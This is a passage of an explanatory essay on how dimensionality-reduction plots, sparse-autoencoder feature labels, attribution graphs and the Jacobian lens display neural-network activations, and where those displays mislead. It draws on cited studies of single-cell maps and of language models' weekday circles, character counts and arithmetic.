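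The best compromise is a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of √2, or about 1.41. No other drawing does better, because any four dots include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the dots are the corners of a four-sided figure, its angles add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 90 or more. If one dot lies inside the triangle made by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 120 or more. By Pythagoras's theorem, the side opposite such an angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two sides.

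PCA will not necessarily produce the square, because these four points vary equally in every direction. It may instead show the pyramid from above one corner, as a triangle with a dot in the middle. A reader could then mistake the fourth photograph for a blend of the other three, although it differs from them as much as they differ from each other.

The problem gets worse with more points. If 10,000 dots are all at least 1 apart, discs of width 1 centered on the dots don't overlap. Together, the discs cover so much of the page that the two most distant dots must be at least 99 apart.

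### The elephant map

Biologists use the same methods to draw maps of cells. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, usually reduce the measurements to a few dozen dimensions with PCA, and then use t-SNE or UMAP to reduce those to two. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compares such maps with the original measurements for several collections of cells, mostly from mice.

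Chari and Pachter calculated that keeping every distance between 10,000 cells accurate to within 20 per cent would take at least 1,842 dimensions in the hardest cases. Points that already lie on a plane need only two, but the real cells did not lie on a plane. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and the 30 nearest on the map, then divided the number of cells on only one list by the number on at least one. The average was consistently above 0.7. Lists that share 13 cells, for example, give 34/47, or 0.72, so more than half of a typical cell's neighbours on the map were not its neighbours in the original data.

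Chari and Pachter found millions of small groups of cells in which every cell was equally far from the others. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but both kinds of group had the same scattered pattern on the map. Changing the setting for the number of neighbours could make whole populations of cells seem to appear or disappear. When Chari and Pachter fitted UMAP to real cells and then used it to place evenly spread artificial points, the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

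Chari and Pachter wrote a program called Picasso to show how little the shape of a map can mean. It arranges cells in any outline while trying to preserve the distances between them. A map shaped like an elephant preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the spread within each type better. They concluded that researchers should treat such maps as cartoons to draw after an analysis and should not use them to explore data.

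Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but replied that both measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They tested how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map correctly predicted its type. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62 per cent of the time with the elephant and two-dimensional PCA. The type labels came from earlier computer groupings of the same cells, which could have favoured some methods. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells of known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

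The reply shows that the maps are less arbitrary than the elephant, but it also supports part of the criticism, because even the best maps kept fewer than 40 per cent of each cell's exact neighbours. Cell types also looked more separate on the maps than in the original data. Lause and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, since distances between lists of thousands of numbers can hide real groups. But *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes exaggerated differences between groups as a known fault of these methods, and presents a tool that shows readers where a map has stretched or squeezed the data.

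Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for measurements. A reader may therefore take two neighbouring dots as probably the same type of cell, but should not conclude that a gap twice as wide means twice the difference. Islands on the map are also weak confirmation of a computer's grouping of the cells. Common software uses the same list of neighbours for both, so both can contain the same mistake.

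### Seven days on a circle

Chari and Pachter chose the elephant's outline themselves, but nobody chose the circle that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they used sparse autoencoders to look for groups of related features. When they plotted one group with PCA, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Months also formed a circle in calendar order.

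Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so the calendar order is unlikely to be luck. The choice of view did matter, because the circle usually appeared in the second and third PCA directions rather than the first two. But the flat plot did not create the order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the full activations for each day, without projecting them, and found that the shortest round trip through the seven averages follows calendar order.

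Engels and colleagues then tested whether language models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2, an older model, also has the circle in its activations but got only 8 right, about as many as guessing would give.

For the intervention test, they fitted a circle to the activations and gave day d, counting from Monday as 0, the position

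(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

On the circle, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). The researchers replaced one day's position with another's and set the layer's other activations at that token to their averages, so that they held no information about the day. If the network uses the circle, moving Monday to Thursday should change its answer to "What day is two days after Monday?" from Wednesday to Saturday.

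In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. In one layer of Mistral, the score for the new answer was on average 2.58 higher than the score for the old one, which makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the old one (e^2.58). With the circle that the autoencoder had found, instead of one fitted to these prompts, the difference was 2.01.

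The network therefore uses these positions to compute its answer. But the experiment moved activations only between the positions for the seven days. It could have succeeded with any seven positions that the later layers could distinguish, so it does not show that the line between the dots represents anything.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. On the circle above, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. The point halfway along the curve lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.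 If the curve matters, moving along it should take the model's answer through the days in between.

Along the curve, the probability moved steadily from each day to the next, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also compared the distances between days in the activations with those in the model's outputs. The correlation was 0.99 when they measured both along the curves, but 0.89 when they measured the activations in a straight line. When they used months instead of days, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

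However, they had moved the activations in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues moved them in layer 2, which leaves the network more layers to process the change. The output then changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the network were rounding to the nearest day.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the positions between days might represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activations towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might show the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found a similar shift, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

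An intervention test showed that the model represents the time of day, but not on the circle. The researchers had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a different direction, taken from the difference between early and late times, shifted the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other.

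When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the prompt named one day with certainty.

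This is good evidence against reading the circle as a continuous scale, at least for time of day and doubt. It may not apply to quantities that vary continuously, such as colour, because there are only seven days. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the weekday words cause part of the rounding, although weaker rounding remained when they removed those words from the possible outputs.

### When a pattern counts as a representation

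*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under these criteria, a pattern of activations represents something if it carries information about that thing, the network uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong.

The first criterion is easy to meet. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person's heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves about past sunlight. GPT-2's circle carries information about the day, but the model's near-random answers give no sign that it uses the circle to calculate dates.

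Baker and colleagues use the example of a person wearing glasses that swap left and right to explain why the third criterion is needed. At first, the person reaches to the wrong side, as if the brain had misrepresented where things are. Yet the signals from the eyes carry as much information as before, because each position still produces its own signal. A theory based only on information therefore can't explain the mistake.

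*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, offers evidence on all three criteria. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it must track how many characters the line already contains.

A formula that estimates the count from the activations' position along a single straight direction accounts for 98.5 per cent of the count's variation. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six PCA directions capture 95 per cent of the variation between these averages. The curve looks like a helix in the first three directions and has a more complicated twist in the other three, so a picture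 of the helix alone leaves out half the directions.

To test whether the network uses the curve, they took a prompt in which the line was 42 characters long and the limit was 50. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the network should start a new line. They then changed the count to c by replacing one average with another:

new activations = old activations − average for 42 + average for c

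If c is 30, the word fits, because 30 + 10 is only 40. Changing the count within the six directions was enough to change whether the network broke the line. Removing these directions mainly damaged predictions where a line break came next.

The count can also be wrong. Programmers use "@@" in lists of changes to code, where it marks a point from which a new count might start. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. Parts of the network that normally draw information from the previous line break now also drew it from the "@@", and the network no longer predicted the line break, which it had previously predicted with a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mainly came from code. This suggests that "@@" interfered with the count, and that the effect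 wasn't simply due to inserting something strange, although Gurnee and colleagues call this only one possible interpretation.

### What the circle resembles

The weekday circle exists in the network only in the sense that a formula gives small distances between some lists of activations and large distances between others. Activations have no visible arrangement for the plot to resemble, whereas the ring around M87* has a shape in the sky. The dots correspond structurally to the lists, since neighbouring dots stand for lists that differ little. They also correspond to the days, because the week returns to Monday after Sunday. A homomorphism that preserves only the order of the days is enough for this second correspondence, so the circle could as well be an oval.

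Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asks whether the structures that researchers describe in networks are discoveries or constructions. The calendar order of the weekdays is a discovery because it is present in the full activations. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the smooth line through the dots from seven averages, and Gupta and colleagues found no meaning in the gaps between the dots, so the line is a construction.

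A shortage of space also partly explains the shape of the character-count curve. A network has to keep many counts distinguishable in a few directions while giving neighbouring counts similar activations. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling all the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve, although the simulation involved no counting. "Helix" is also only a loose description. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to a language model's activations for counts from 20 to 300, and the helix accounted for only 18 per cent of their variation.

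A researcher could replace the weekday plot with a table of the 21 distances between pairs of days. The table contains no circle, but it can give the distances between the full activations accurately, which the plot cannot. A reader could work out from the table that each day is closest to the days before and after it, though most people would see this much more easily in the plot.

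## Words and graphs as displays of a language model's activations

Researchers also represent a language model's activations with passages of text in which some words are shaded, short labels, and diagrams in which arrows join labelled boxes. Unlike the dots for the weekdays, a label such as "basketball" does not preserve the order of the activations it describes or the distances between them. The label is an arbitrary code, so readers need a key to know which activations it stands for.

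### Rewriting activations as a few features

Researchers often label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns a layer's activations x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction d for each feature and adds these directions up to rebuild the activations:

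x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Apart from constant factors, training makes this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the real and the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and the researcher chooses its weight λ.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C reconstruct the activations exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for 3A + 4B and 0.5 for 5C, so training favours C, and the display shows one feature. An autoencoder without C would show two features for the same activations. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly inexact, because the loss is lowest when C has a strength of 4.95 instead of 5.

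Some autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) kept the 32 strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. Their largest model, Pythia-6.9b, has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, and they used 64 times as many features, or 262,144.

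### Shaded text and a label

To display a feature, a program runs a large collection of text through the model and prints passages in which the feature was active, shading each token by the feature's strength. Someone then reads the passages and writes a label, though researchers usually have another language model do this because there are so many features. As with the six grey squares, a reader can use the stored numbers to check the shades but not the label.

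Labels can be wrong even about the passages they summarise. Heap and colleagues show one feature, from a network with random weights, whose strongest examples all contain "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic label describes nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Another feature responds to the word "papers", and its label describes written documents, although one of its top examples is about abrasive papers.

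A label that fits the strongest examples may also fail for weaker ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature that is active on "Michael Jordan" but more active on the word "synergy". Someone who labelled it from its top examples would miss its response to the basketball player. The paper's displays therefore include passages from the whole range between the feature's maximum and zero. Pictures generated for image units were likewise a poor guide to moderate activations.

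### Scoring a label on new text

If a label is right, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Researchers have automated this test in three ways, each with a language model as the reader. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. In detection, it picks out the passages where at least one token activates the feature. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain tokens marked and identifies which of the marked tokens activate the feature.

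Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing, which takes less compute than simulation and tends to give similar results. They scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the correct examples get ratings of 0.9 and 0.4 and the incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2, the correct example is rated higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the score is 0.75.

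These tests are coarser than the calibration of a thermometer. Fuzzing and detection only check whether a feature is active, not how strongly. Simulation does involve predicting strength, but it is scored by correlation, which ignores scale, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 get a perfect score when the real strengths are 10, 20 and 30.

### Good scores for random networks

Heap and colleagues applied the randomised control to the whole procedure. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some versions kept the learned embeddings, some had random embeddings too, and others were the models in their original state before training. In another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had consistent input numbers.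 They took 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the labels.

For Pythia-6.9b, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest model did relatively badly, but the gap between trained and random networks was smaller in larger models. For two of the models, training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

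Random networks can score well because they still turn different words into different numbers, as did the random BERT that gave a misleading result with a sentiment probe. A feature can therefore respond only to "Stark", which makes its activity easy to predict. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring entropy, or how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature active on a single token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. It rose in the later layers of the trained networks but not in those of the random networks. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many tokens and still predictable from their labels.

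Two earlier results seem to conflict with these findings. One study found that label scores did separate trained single-layer networks from random ones, and another found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the first result fits their own scores for small models. They suggest chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way most words are.

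A defender of autoencoders could also say that the display of a random network is accurate, because its activations distinguish "Stark" from other words. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. After this result, a high average score is still evidence that labels predict activations, but not that the network learned the concepts the labels name.

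### An attribution graph for an acronym

Shaded text shows when a feature is active but not what the feature does. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic draw attribution graphs to show how features lead to a particular output. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, attention moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons process each token separately. The team trained a network similar to the sparse autoencoder to reproduce the perceptrons' output from a small number of active features. They then replaced the perceptrons with this network, and the graph describes the resulting substitute model rather than the original.

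The nodes of the graph are active features, the tokens of the prompt, possible outputs, and errors, which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The strength of an arrow from node s to node t is

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the effect on t of each unit of that activation. If one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, its arrow is 1.5. If another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.2, its arrow is −0.4. Together they give t an input of 1.1. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed so that the arrows add up in this simple way.

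One published graph shows an 18-layer model completing the acronym of an invented organisation. The prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". The words of the prompt are at the bottom of the graph. Arrows lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, then to features labelled "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then to the output. Other features respond to being inside an acronym that already has an N.

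The researchers drew much of this picture by hand. Three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers combined them into one box because only the initial D mattered here. They also wrote the labels themselves because they had found automatic labels less reliable.

As an intervention test, they reversed the sign of all the features in one box at a time in the original model. Reversing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the arrows. This is a larger change than switching a feature off, because a feature that is normally 3 becomes −3, a value it never takes in ordinary use.

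### Arrows in a substitute model

The graph shows what information attention moved but not why, so a word with no arrow to the output may still affect it. "National" has almost no arrows to the output, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where attention goes.

Readers also see only part of the graph. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes the less influential ones. A graph's completeness score measures how much of its nodes' input comes from features and tokens instead of errors. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. Cutting it to 27 nodes made it much easier to read but lowered the score to 0.58.

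The substitute model is a larger source of doubt. It chose the same next token as the original 18-layer model on only about half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right but with less than 80 per cent confidence. For each graph, the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference between the two models, so that their outputs match exactly. These nodes have no incoming arrows or labels. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. Even when their outputs match, the two models may reach the answer in different ways.

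The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how this can happen. A substitute model that imitated one layer at a time produced a chain of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The team's preferred version lets a feature contribute to all later layers, which collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. But the longer graph also contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other, and the shorter one did not. If features in the original model also strengthen each other this way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

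To test how well the arrows describe the original model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the estimated influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching the first one off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the original model and the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short paths through a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones. Anthropic released the software with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so outside researchers can run such tests on openly available models.

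### Words read from the activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method called the Jacobian lens. Without training an autoencoder or writing labels, it estimates which words the activations in a middle layer tend to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text.

Let h be the activations at some layer ℓ, and h_final those near the end of the model. The researchers calculated how much a small change in each number of h changes each number of h_final, and averaged these slopes over 1,000 passages:

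J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J averages the slopes over many texts. For example, if a slope is 2 in one passage and 4 in another, the average over the two is 3. J can therefore be wrong for a text with unusual slopes. To read a new activation, a program multiplies it by J and applies the model's normal output step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The display lists the tokens with the highest scores.

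Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps of this kind produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

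The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any intermediate step. To check, the team also swapped the directions for the answers. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model's layers than swaps of the answer, which supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

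A word may appear in the display even when the model does not use it for the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the display whether the task was to continue the text or to name a famous author in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

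The display can also miss information that the model uses, so a blank readout, like a grey area on a brain map, doesn't show that nothing is there. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't affect the line breaks.

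The lens covers only a small part of the activations. About 25 of its word directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation. Readouts in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either. Each entry is a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Anthropic has run most of the tests so far, using its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

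### Testing the methods on known answers

Researchers can test these methods on data they have made, as the astronomers did when they simulated rings and discs. Heap and colleagues chose 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and generated artificial activations by adding up about five of them at a time. They compared each true direction with the most similar one the autoencoder had learned. The autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly, but only if it had enough features and λ was within a certain range.

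After the researchers passed the artificial activations through a small random network, they no longer knew the correct features of the result, so they judged the autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt the data from a few features. It did only slightly better on outputs that started from real features than on outputs that started from noise with no features. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations from a few features even when nobody put any features into the data.

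A graph needs a stricter test, in which the researcher knows the algorithm as well as the features. One way to know the algorithm is to set a network's weights by hand. Suppose the researcher builds a unit that promotes "basketball" only if the prompt contains both "Michael" and "Jordan". Its activation is max(0, m + j − 1), where m is 1 if "Michael" is present and 0 if not, and j is defined the same way for "Jordan". Suppose also that the two words always occur together in the substitute's training text, and that the substitute learns to copy m.

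| "Michael" | "Jordan" | Built network | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The substitute gives the right output on all the text it was trained on, and needs no error node there, but its graph has an arrow from "Michael" and none from "Jordan". The builder can see at once that the graph is wrong. Someone studying a trained network would have to think of removing "Jordan" and running the original again to find this out.

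Success on such a network does not establish that a method works on a trained language model. In the built network, a single unit does a given job, whereas a trained model may spread the job over many units or do it twice. Heap and colleagues also made their artificial activations sums of a few directions, which is what a sparse autoencoder assumes. Nobody knows how well that assumption fits a large language model. The astronomers had an advantage because the same known formula links both simulated and real sources to the telescopes' recordings. A failure on a built network is more informative than a success, since a method that gets a simple known algorithm wrong is unlikely to do better on a complicated unknown one.

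Trained models can provide partial ground truth when a task has a known intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of such prompts, including arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The Jacobian lens found the expected word more reliably than two older methods on all six. Its advantage over the logit lens, which applies the output step directly to the middle layers, was clear on four sets and modest on two. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order. The comparison assumes that the model uses the expected intermediate step, but it may not if it has memorised the answer.

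Addition allows a more complete check, because researchers can test every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and drew a grid for each feature, shading each square by the feature's activation on that problem. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular total, and a regular pattern of dots means it responds to the last digits. The grid shows the feature's activation on every one of these problems, so a label such as "numbers ending in 6 and 9" has to fit all of them, not just the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

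The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When the team suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the answer was 91. In both cases only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate, but the graph did not reliably predict the new digit.
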